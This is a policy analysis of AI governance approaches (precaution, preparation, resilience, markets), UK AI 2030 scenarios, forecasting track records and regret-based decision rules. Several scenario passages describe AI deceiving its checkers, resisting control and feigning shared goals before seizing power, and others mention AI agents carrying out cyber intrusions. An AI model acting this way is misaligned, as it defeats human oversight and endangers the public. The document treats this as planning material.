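Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. Companies could keep building what he calls Tool AI, which may be very powerful but does not combine all three at that level.

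His argument has four steps. Developers train these systems without being able to predict or explain what they do. Once a system matches people at AI research, competition and its own abilities will probably lead to superintelligence. People could not control a superintelligence. A powerful system is extremely hard to withdraw once it is in wide use.

To support the third step, Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose staff works a hundred times as fast as she does. If she took a long weekend, she would come back to about a year's worth of decisions. He thinks the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact," though he concedes that the formal results behind this claim are less thorough than a proof in pure mathematics. Someone who rejects this step could still accept the rest of the argument as a reason for great caution, but would have a weaker case for a ban.

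In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short *Statement on Superintelligence* that takes this position. It calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

These proposals change who bears the burden of proof. In most industries a company may sell a product unless the government can show that it is dangerous, but a company selling a new medicine must first show that it is safe and effective. The difference matters most under deep uncertainty, because neither side can prove its case, so the burden of proof decides the outcome. Suppose a developer wants to train a system, and no one can say even roughly how likely a disaster is. On the same evidence, the training goes ahead if the government has to prove danger, but not if the developer has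 to prove safety.

Aguirre also wants the developer to meet its burden before building the system. He argues that once a company has spent a fortune on a system, there will be enormous pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal it. Experience in 2026 partly supports him. The July intrusion happened during a test, so a rule that covered only product releases would have applied too late. But OpenAI canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, so a company can sometimes build a system and still decide not to release it.

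No developer could prove its system safe today by explaining how the model works, since the leading interpretability groups have given up on a complete explanation for now. Requiring proof of safety would therefore amount in practice to a ban for some years, which Aguirre would accept. But the statement does not specify who would measure scientific consensus or how much agreement would be enough, and a government that adopted it would need to settle both questions before a company applied for permission.

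Winter and Bullock object that a strict precautionary rule ignores the harm it may do itself. AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and deaths during a ban from diseases that AI might have cured are also irreversible. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would make catastrophe less likely overall, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research. Aguirre answers that a state would gain nothing by building AGI first, because AGI would take power from its builders instead of giving it to them, and the Chinese Communist Party would lose control along with the rest of humanity. This argument can discourage a race only if governments believe it. Bessent discussed rogue AI agents with China's vice premier in September, but Trump said soon afterward that he did not want an AI safety deal with China, as Stan reports.

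A more practical dispute concerns enforcement. Aguirre would put hard caps on the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI. He compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, because a single company makes the machines that etch advanced chips and another makes the vast majority of the chips. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like uranium, because the techniques are well known and rivals can match the most advanced models within months.

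Both are partly right. A cap on chips could probably stop a company from training a much larger model next year, but it could not recall a model that people have already downloaded. The cap would also become less effective as researchers found ways to do more with less computing power, as Aguirre acknowledges.

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to bear the heavier burden of proof, especially for what they call extraordinary interventions. They look for three features: the measure responds to harm that has not happened yet, restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. An emergency order halting AI training would have all three, while a ban that a legislature passed after full debate would lack the third.

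The most sensible rule may be to let the burden of proof depend on whether a mistake can be undone. A hospital that buys a bad AI scheduling tool can go back to its old one, so the government should have to justify interfering. A company that wants to let a system design its successors with little human involvement should have to show that it can stop the process. Aguirre's own proposal for tiered regulation points in this direction, with lighter rules for weaker and more specialized systems.

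Another objection to precaution is that it is politically infeasible. Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that an international ban or a moratorium on data centers had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That may still be true, but the politics are changing. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Those voters may have been more concerned about electricity bills than superintelligence. Even so, planners should not permanently rule out a policy because it had little chance of becoming law in April.

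### Prepare without restricting

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality," in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build up the information, staff and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. The measures include requiring companies to report on their most advanced models, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, helping companies guard their models against theft, and hiring far more experts. Winter and Bullock also want legislatures to leave some definitions to agencies, which can update them faster. A Californian bill vetoed by the governor in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

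The "radical" part is that Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost unlimited money and effort on such measures, even if a given measure has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing. The reasoning holds for measures with a large enough payoff. A $10 billion program with a 5 percent chance of success breaks even if success is worth $200 billion, which is small next to the effects of a new industrial revolution. But the number of qualified people is limited, so an agency still has to choose which measures to staff first.

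(Winter and Bullock criticize "anticipatory governance," by which they mean writing rules for technologies that governments predict. The OECD's version, which stresses information and adaptable rules, is quite close to what they recommend.)

Their case rests on four stated assumptions, and a reader who rejects one of them does not have to reject the whole approach.

The argument for near-unlimited spending assumes, first, that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Cheaper measures are justified even without that assumption, because existing models can already break into well-defended computer systems. One such measure, an abandoned US reporting rule, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, by Winter and Bullock's estimate.

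The second assumption is that no one knows what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm they will cause, or how best to govern them. This uncertainty is the reason for holding off on restrictions. Aguirre in effect rejects this assumption, since he thinks loss of control is extremely likely, and on that view it makes little sense to wait. Someone equally confident that AI was harmless would have no reason to prepare.

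Third, Winter and Bullock assume that a transformative technology with military uses will inevitably need some government oversight, because without it the new powers would sit idle or invite abuse. This is the hardest assumption to deny after June 2026, when an administration that opposes regulation intervened anyway. Some people would prefer private regulators, but Winter and Bullock point out that the leading proposals still need a competent government office to license and supervise those regulators.

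The fourth is that governments need years to build this capacity. If they could hire the experts and set up secure channels in a few weeks, they could safely rely on markets until trouble came, but there is little sign that they can. AI companies can pay far more than governments do, and Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart gets.

In a web version of the essay, Winter and Bullock list a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will likely outweigh its risks. The full text omits it from the list but later relies on a similar rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. The advice against restrictions depends on some such belief, but the advice to build capacity does not, and it also holds up well when most of the other assumptions are weakened. A government can therefore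 build capacity without accepting the advice against restrictions.

Winter and Bullock promise "negligible burdens" on AI companies. They note that companies did not object to the basic idea of the abandoned reporting rule and that some have asked for mandatory audits. Critics might say this approach suits the industry, but industry support does not make a policy wrong, and companies may reasonably prefer competent regulators to panicked ones. A better test than negligible burden is whether the burden is small compared with the harm a measure could prevent. A requirement to contain dangerous experiments and rehearse shutting them down would cost developers money, but it might have prevented the July intrusion.

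A bigger gap is that Winter and Bullock never say when a government should use the powers it has built. They refer to a time when it "becomes clear" that regulation is needed and mention rules that take effect when a stated condition occurs, but they propose no conditions. Unlike a financial option, theirs has no expiry date and no set price at which the holder can use it. If "clear" means that most experts agree, governments may wait as long as they would have under the market-led approach. Bullock acknowledges that people will disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough.

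Governments may also have too little time to respond. OpenAI first warned about Astra's hacking ability 27 days before the model's release. If an agency needed one month to confirm such a warning, three to draft a rule and another two to consult the public, the rule would be ready about five months after the release.

Emergency powers would be faster, but Winter and Bullock choose not to ask for more of them because they reasonably fear that a government could use such powers against its critics. They cite a dispute in which the Department of War appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. They propose that Congress and the White House supervise overzealous agencies, but this is less reassuring if the White House itself is overreaching.

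The best solution is probably for a legislature to do the slow work of debating a rule now, specify the conditions under which it takes effect, and let an agency apply it within days once those conditions are met. This would keep most of the benefits of optionality, but the government would have to make some of the decisions that Winter and Bullock would rather postpone.

### Make society harder to damage

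The three approaches so far focus mostly on AI companies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, pay more attention to everyone else. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider the technology transformative, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. For example, AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone also reforms them.

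They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want the central defense against AI risks to be resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In cybersecurity, this includes finding and fixing flaws in the systems of hospitals, schools and power grids. In biosecurity, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA. Both help whether an attack involves an American model, a Chinese model or no AI.

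The case for building resilience is strongest where restrictions can only delay a threat. Suppose that freely available models are six months behind the best ones, and that a country's hospitals need two years to secure their computers. Even a perfect restriction on the best models leaves the hospitals exposed for eighteen months. The restriction still helps, but only if the hospitals use those six months to work on their security. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that a defense that depends on controlling a few companies could collapse after a single breakthrough that makes training cheap.

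Some of this work has begun, even under a US administration that prefers to leave safety to the companies. According to FedScoop, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency run a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept the objection that slow adoption protects people's jobs better than it protects their computers, since attackers do not wait for organizations to adopt a model. Their essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. They reply that security researchers have for years had "superhuman" tools for finding software flaws. These tools were freely available, and they strengthened defenses because defenders could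 use them too and had better access to the systems they were protecting.

That precedent is encouraging but limited. The older tools found flaws for people to exploit, whereas in 2026 AI agents have carried out whole intrusions. Resilience also depends on society surviving the first few failures and learning from them. That is a reasonable assumption for most cyberattacks, but much less so for an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, where there may be no good way to recover.

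Resilience is also difficult for governments because it requires work from legislators, many agencies and thousands of hospitals and utilities, while a ban requires the cooperation of a handful of companies. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US federal government's record on resilience as underwhelming. They think this is a reason to improve ordinary policymaking, and that governments that fail to do so will end up taking more drastic and less effective action later.

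The position depends most on the idea that AI will not soon speed up its own development beyond what institutions can absorb. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that transformative economic and social effects would take decades. Kapoor and colleagues now plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research. Their first results suggest that it can't, since expert reviewers firmly rejected papers that AI agents had written. But the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic suggests that this test could miss the change it is meant to detect, because AI may greatly speed up a company's research without being able to write a good paper alone.

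### The charge that AGI talk is hype

All four approaches assume that the possibility of AGI is worth debating. Some scholars think even this is a mistake, and that talk of AGI distorts policy.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints, from "deep hype," a promise to transform civilization at some undefined time. No one can yet check such a promise, so it can attract money and attention for years. AGI's promoters can present it as imminent when they want investment and light regulation, and as distant when someone asks for results. They also gain influence over the rules by presenting themselves as the people who understand the danger. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the US Senate about advanced AI in 2023 while another of his ventures, Worldcoin, was selling an identity system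 for the age of AI. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, arguing that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies and that people use the idea to direct resources and organize how they see the world.

Belsunces Gonçalves makes a good point about vagueness, and OpenAI's shifting tests of AGI fit it. A ministry can also spend so much time on superintelligence that it neglects the faulty software already deciding who gets benefits.

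However, someone's financial interest in a claim does not show that the claim is false. Drug companies, for example, profit from vaccines that work. Belsunces Gonçalves's claim that AGI lacks "technical feasibility" has also held up poorly. Investigators could examine the July intrusion in detail, and outside testers could check how well Astra hacks, so at least some of the warnings are no longer only about an undefined future.

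Dismissing the subject also has political drawbacks. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage with AI and so has ceded the debate to the right. It supports this with a quote from Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, which won't persuade anyone who already suspects OpenAI of promoting the topic. But critics of hype want more democratic control over technology, and they are unlikely to get it by staying out of the discussion.

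The critique is one more reason for planners not to base spending on the word "AGI" and to favor measures that would be worth having for today's systems.

### When to change approach

Few governments should follow one approach for everything. Liability works for harms that a company can pay for, and work on resilience and government capacity is worth starting now under almost any view of the future. Developers should bear the burden of proof for the few activities whose effects no one could reverse. Before officials compare particular policies numerically, they should write down which approach they are following and what would change their minds. Bessent's shift after the banks' warnings shows that officials can change their minds, though he would have done so sooner if he had known beforehand what to look for.

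The observations below are suggestions.

| Approach | Assumption about speed | Assumption about reversibility | What the government must do well | What should change its holder's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets and existing law | Courts and companies can keep up | Money can make up for most harm | Enforce the law and identify who caused the harm | A near miss that could have cost more than the developer is worth: move to preparation, and to precaution for that activity |
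| Precaution | Progress could suddenly run out of control | The worst mistakes are permanent | Agree on limits with rivals and verify them | Developers correctly predict the dangerous abilities and behavior of several models in a row, and outsiders confirm it: move to preparation. Small, cheap computers can train dangerous models: put more into resilience |
| Preparation | Unknown, but there will be time to act after a clear warning | Bad early rules are hard to remove | Hire experts, keep secrets and use new powers with restraint | Models repeatedly reach the public before officials can respond to warnings: move to precaution for the most dangerous models. Progress stalls for several years: move toward markets |
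| Resilience | Capabilities grow fast, but society changes slowly | Society can recover and learn | Coordinate many agencies, utilities and hospitals | AI sharply speeds up AI research at several companies, or damage from attacks keeps rising despite well-funded defenses: add restrictions on developers |

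## Writing scenarios for advanced AI

Each of these approaches depends on beliefs about how fast AI will improve and how well society will cope. Officials often don't write these beliefs down, and one reason to develop scenarios is that it requires them to. The UK's Government Office for Science has published two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030, which together show how to develop scenarios and how quickly they go out of date.

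### From 32 combinations to five stories

The Government Office for Science hurriedly wrote its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. More than 70 experts contributed, according to the office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025).

The team began by choosing factors that were both important and highly uncertain. An aging population, for example, matters a great deal to a health ministry but would not qualify, because demographers can predict it fairly well and it should look the same in every scenario. The team settled on five factors: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can get access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. It then described two extremes for each that were plausible by 2030, which gives 32 possible combinations.

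Many of those combinations make no sense, and the team removed them by checking each outcome against every other. This requires only 40 judgments, because five factors form ten pairs and each pair has four combinations. If the experts agreed that people would never rely most heavily on the least capable systems, that one judgment would remove eight of the 32 futures. Thirteen remained, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, not the five most likely.

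Experts can also build their own assumptions into the pairwise check. No scenario in the first set combined poor safety with heavy use, perhaps because it seemed obvious that people would avoid dangerous systems, but one in the second set does. A team using this method should therefore record which combinations it rejected and why, and review that record whenever it revises its scenarios.

### The June 2026 revision

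For its second set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science kept the method but rewrote all the stories. It made the effect on jobs a separate factor from adoption, because a country can use AI widely without losing many jobs. That made six factors, each scored from 1 to 5. The scores cover the range of plausible outcomes for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI much better than in mid-2026.

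The five scenarios follow three capability paths. In the first two scenarios, progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In the next two, progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In the last, progress accelerates until AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labor displacement | Global cooperation |
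|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

It would be a mistake to add up a row, since a 5 is good news for security and bad news for labor displacement. (An annex to the report also gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution where the scenario itself has a 3, so anyone copying the numbers should take them from the scenarios.)

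The scenarios are most useful when compared in pairs. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best models. Small firms and criminals can both adapt them cheaply, and criminals use them to run automated hacking campaigns that last for weeks. China becomes the main AI supplier outside the United States and Europe.

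Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a level of capability. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people still direct and check most of the work, partly because computing power is scarce. The economy booms and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies serve most users, and only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs. Tax revenue falls while welfare spending rises.

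Slow Burn and Take-Off differ most:

| Factor | Slow Burn | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended work and new ideas. | From 2029 AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, after taking over AI research. |
| Distribution and access | A market correction in 2028 pushes developers to compete on price, and open models narrow the gap. | A partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best systems. The public gets them about six months late. |
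| Security | Agents sometimes delete files or fall to hijackers, but defenses generally keep up with attacks. | The leading system has hidden goals, resists control and already runs critical systems. |
| Adoption | Liability, unreliability and public opposition limit what people let AI do. | Companies and governments adopt quickly for fear of falling behind. |
| Labor displacement | Mostly junior and routine jobs, often through reduced hiring. | Unemployment rises above recession levels while the economy grows fast. |
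| Global cooperation | Rivalry continues, but strong cyber defenses prevent serious escalation. | An arms race as tense as the Cold War. |

Slow Burn and Take-Off could look alike for some time to an official who only counted incidents. Slow Burn has few serious incidents because the systems are mostly under control. In Take-Off, incidents appear isolated and the fixes appear to work because the system is deceiving the people who check it. To tell the two scenarios apart, a government would have to track other measures, such as how much AI research is automated and how much of the power grid or payment system people have handed over to AI.

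### No probabilities, and no British policy

The office chose not to estimate how likely each scenario is. This lets experts who disagree about whether Take-Off has a 5 or a 50 percent chance discuss what the government should do if it happens. It also gives officials less excuse to prepare only for the scenario rated most likely.

However, a department with a fixed budget has to decide how much weight to give each scenario. For example, a measure that costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage, but only in Take-Off, is worth buying if Take-Off has more than a 5 percent chance. The set does not indicate whether it does. Users may treat the five stories as equally likely, which would mean a 40 percent chance that progress slows and a 20 percent chance that it accelerates. No one has argued for those numbers, which follow only from how many stories the office wrote for each path.

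Britain's Department of Health and Social Care weighted the scenarios in another way when it adapted them. It took highly capable AI as given and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, each of which it extended further into the future. Then it interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI companies about whether the results were credible. The choice is easy to defend on current trends, but it amounts to giving Slow Burn and Open Frontier no weight at all. The exercise could not show what would happen to a hospital that had spent heavily on AI if progress then slowed. Departments should at least write down the weights that their choices imply. (There are ways to compare policies when people cannot agree on the weights.)

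The scenarios also leave out any new policy by the British government, for much the same reason that a medical trial has a control group. If a future already contained a policy, no one could see what difference the policy made. As a result, almost no one expects any of the five futures to happen. The Government Office for Science wrote in the first set that it was "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. Leaving out policy also omits the harm that governments can do, for instance through a panicked emergency rule.

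Keeping policy out of a scenario completely is also hard. Augmented Growth gets its top score for cooperation because allies, including Britain and the other Five Eyes intelligence partners, have agreed on safety standards. A department that used this scenario to test a proposal for joint safety standards would be assuming that the proposal had already succeeded.

### How quickly the dates move

The office dated the first set of scenarios January 2024 but did not publish it until April 2025, when the evidence was well over a year old. The office later renamed some of the scenarios. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because by 2026 it thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if progress slowed.

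The second set came out on June 15, 2026 and was becoming outdated within months. In Slow Burn, AI still has trouble producing new insights in 2030, but by October 2026 AI had already solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Officials should therefore no longer treat Slow Burn as the least that AI could do by 2030. The scenario is not quite ruled out, because it allows AI to beat experts in fields where a computer can check the answer.

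Take-Off's bigger problem is that it begins in 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026), published five months after Take-Off, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasters, who work at the AI Futures Project, all also expect that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers. The most extreme story in the British set therefore starts more than a year after the date by which some of them give even odds that AI will surpass top experts.

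The group's dates have moved in both directions. In its best-known work, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. By January 2026 the group had postponed its forecast for superintelligence to about 2034, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian report on a Guardian story. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 percent. An event that the scenario placed two years after its publication in April 2025 would arrive in May 2028 at the first pace and in December 2027 at the second.

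Forecast dates then began to move earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for when a company would rather lose all its software engineers than its AI moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they were somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they read METR's study of Anthropic and concluded that AI was speeding up the company's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Their August model had given that less than a 4 percent chance, even with the settings of the forecaster who expected the fastest progress.

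The November forecast deserves serious attention, but it depends heavily on one study of one company. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3, which would presumably weaken the case for 2027. The forecast also assumes that no one deliberately slows development, so it too leaves out a possible effect of policy.

Others expect a slower course. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI replacing top AI researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and worries that people are treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Malcolm Murray, a risk expert who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, was more skeptical in January, according to tportal. He argued that AI would need many more practical skills to cope with the real world, and that society's enormous inertia would delay any thorough change. His first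 argument looks weaker after a year of rapid progress, but society could still be slow to change even if the November forecasters are right about the technology.

A government can write its scenarios without first deciding who is right. As thezvi argues, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later. A scenario could therefore start with an event instead of a year. Take-Off could begin "when a leading company no longer needs its human researchers," and each department could work through it with that event in 2027, 2029 and 2033. The scenario would stay usable when the forecasts changed, and officials would learn which preparations took too long for the earliest date.

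### How good forecasters have been

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with predictions by several groups, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

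Some of the misses were large. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on a hard mathematics test called FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 94 percent in September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and if formal checks confirm the result, the median was about 28 years too late.

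A forecaster can understand the causes of progress and still get the date wrong. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need and how soon developers would have it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing that computing power would drive the current boom, but her central estimate for AGI's arrival, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late.

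There is also some evidence of the opposite error, predicting advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that four of the five prominent predictions whose dates had passed by August had failed for this reason. One was the claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and five is a very small sample. Forecasters who work closely together can also disagree. FutureSearch (2025), which helped produce the forecast behind *AI 2027*, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as its partners expected.

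Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that it has not had one. People underestimated what AI would be able to do but were about right on how little it would change the economy in the short run. Scenario writers should probably give AI capabilities and economic effects separate timetables.

### A set with two endings for each story

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each and lists the assumptions behind every one. The centre built the scenarios mainly around whether progress becomes rapid because AI does AI research or instead levels off, and whether one actor dominates or many compete. It did not include a business-as-usual scenario because it thinks that even existing AI will change society if enough people use it.

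The lists of assumptions are the best feature, because the assumptions are separate and an official can cross out the failed ones and keep the rest. In the scenario called Plateau, a shortage of data and money has stopped companies from training ever-larger models by late 2026, and progress has leveled off. That did not happen. The Government Office for Science reports that outside funding for AI companies grew by more than 200 percent in 2025, and Todd puts the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. But Plateau also assumes that businesses take years to fit AI into complicated work, which may well still be true.

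Scenarios with two endings help fill a gap in the British set. In the only British scenario with very rapid progress, the leading system is also secretly working against its operators, so planners cannot use it to consider rapid progress with AI that behaves well. The Centre for Future Generations tells one story of rapid progress up to early 2030 and then gives it two endings. In one, AI systems run most of the economy and broadly look after people, who slowly lose interest in politics. In the other, most of the systems had only pretended to share human goals, and they seize power in 2032. People living through 2029 could not have known which ending was coming, so a planner can ask which decisions before 2030 would have been wise in both.

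The drawback is that these are long, vivid stories, with named companies and scenes set inside them. Details make a story easier to believe but less likely to come true. If a story contains eight independent details and each has a 75 percent chance of being right, there is a 10 percent chance that all eight are. The British format, with six scores and a few paragraphs on each factor, is duller but makes it harder to mistake a scenario for a prediction.

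### Common faults

A set with an odd number of scenarios tends to have a comfortable one in the middle, which readers often take for the forecast. In the British set this is Augmented Growth. The office deliberately excluded mostly favorable futures from its first set and added this one to the second for balance. That is reasonable, since a set of only disasters might persuade officials that nothing they do will help. But Augmented Growth needs a good deal of luck. Dangerous incidents have to be bad enough that developers and governments improve safety, but not so bad that they cause lasting damage, and allies have to agree on standards. A workshop should never use it without Transformation Economy, which has the same technology and a much worse result.

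Scenarios also tend to contain too few surprises, because writers want each step to follow from the last. To address this, the office recommends a separate exercise in which users disrupt a scenario with a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an event that no one expected. Its examples are rather mild, such as countries unexpectedly all supporting the same safety standards.

The scenarios with more adoption assume that Britain keeps its access to foreign AI models, but US export controls briefly took two of Anthropic's models out of public use that June, the month of publication. Planners could use a similar loss of access as a harsher shock. For example, a British department that relied on an American model for benefits claims could work out what it would do on the first morning without it.

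The last fault is to assume that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally do this, and those that score 3 or more for capability always score 4 or 5 for adoption. No scenario has highly capable AI that most organizations barely use, although that is arguably closest to what forecasters have seen so far. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) argues that institutions would need more than a decade to absorb the AI that companies had already deployed by April, even if all progress stopped.

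A government using the British set should therefore write a sixth scenario, with a 5 for capability, a 2 for adoption and a 1 for labor displacement. In it, hospitals and councils would still be arguing about liability and procurement, while criminals, who don't face these delays, would be using the best systems they could get. The labor ministry would see little change in its figures. The treasury would have to pay for much stronger cyber defenses without the extra tax revenue from an AI boom.

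## Comparing policies when probabilities are disputed

The British scenarios come without probabilities, and forecasters disagree so much about rapid progress that a ministry could find an expert to support almost any probability. One way to choose a policy anyway is to estimate how badly each one would turn out in each future and then apply a decision rule. Two sensible rules can lead to different policies from the same estimates.

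### Three decision rules

Let *L*(*i*, *j*) be the loss if the government adopts policy *i* and future *j* occurs. The loss can include money, deaths and anything else the government cares about, as long as they are all measured on the same scale.

If people agree on the probability *p*(*j*) of each future, the standard rule is to choose the policy with the smallest expected loss:

*E*(*i*) = *p*(1) × *L*(*i*, 1) + *p*(2) × *L*(*i*, 2) + … , with one term for each future.

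Without agreed probabilities, a government could instead choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss:

*W*(*i*) = the largest value of *L*(*i*, *j*) across all futures *j*.

This rule needs no probabilities, but it can be far too cautious. Anyone who followed it strictly would never cross a road, for example. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of economists' models of climate policy, describes the rule's results as "often too conservative."

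A less extreme rule uses regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done there:

*R*(*i*, *j*) = *L*(*i*, *j*) − the smallest loss that any available policy achieves in future *j*.

The government finds each policy's largest regret across the scenarios and chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret in a scenario is the harm under that policy minus the harm under the best available policy, so it excludes harm that no available policy could have prevented.

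### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering three policies: wait, impose strict licensing now, or prepare legal powers and the triggers for using them. The numbers in this example are invented, and the losses are in arbitrary units.

| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Strict licensing now | 30 | 25 | 80 | 80 |
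| Prepare powers and triggers | 5 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

Licensing causes large losses if progress slows, because the country gives up useful products to avoid a danger that never comes. A policy's regret in each column is its number minus the smallest number in that column, which is 0 for slow progress, 20 for continued progress and 80 for take-off.

| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
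|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| Strict licensing now | 30 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Prepare powers and triggers | 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Licensing has the smallest worst-case loss, at 80, but preparing has the smallest maximum regret, at 20. The worst-case rule depends only on the losses under take-off here, because every policy does worst in that scenario. Regret also reflects the 30 units that licensing wastes if progress slows.

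Probabilities can be useful even when people disagree about them. If slow and continued progress are equally likely and the probability of take-off is *p*, the expected loss is 27.5 + 52.5*p* for licensing and 12.5 + 87.5*p* for preparing. The two are equal when *p* is about 43 percent, and licensing is better above that. An official who thinks take-off has a 10 percent chance and a colleague who thinks it has a 40 percent chance therefore don't need to resolve their disagreement, since both should choose to prepare. Waiting, with an expected loss of 20 + 180*p*, is worse than preparing at any value of *p*.

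Now suppose the government prepares its powers but uses them too late, so that the loss from take-off is 160 instead of 100. The maximum regret from preparing is then 80, which is higher than the maximum regret from licensing. The probability of take-off above which licensing has the lower expected loss falls from 43 percent to about 16 percent, so the official who said 40 percent should switch to licensing.

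In November, the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts before 2028. Suppose the chance of take-off were the same, though the two events aren't quite the same. If the government acts in time, the crossover falls within that range and the choice is debatable. If it acts late, the whole range lies above the crossover.

A short delay can change which policy has the lower regret. Preparing ties with licensing when the take-off loss from preparing reaches 110. If each month of delay adds 10 units, preparing loses its advantage after one month. The hypothetical agency described earlier, whose rule was ready about five months after the model's release, would be far too late.

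The case for preparing therefore depends on governments acting in time, so it matters that Winter and Bullock name no conditions for using the powers they want governments to build. When a ministry compares policies, it should use the figure for late action unless it can show that it would act within weeks.

### Robust decision making

Real policies could face more than three possible futures, and officials can change a policy after seeing where it fails. Researchers at RAND developed a method called robust decision making that accounts for both.

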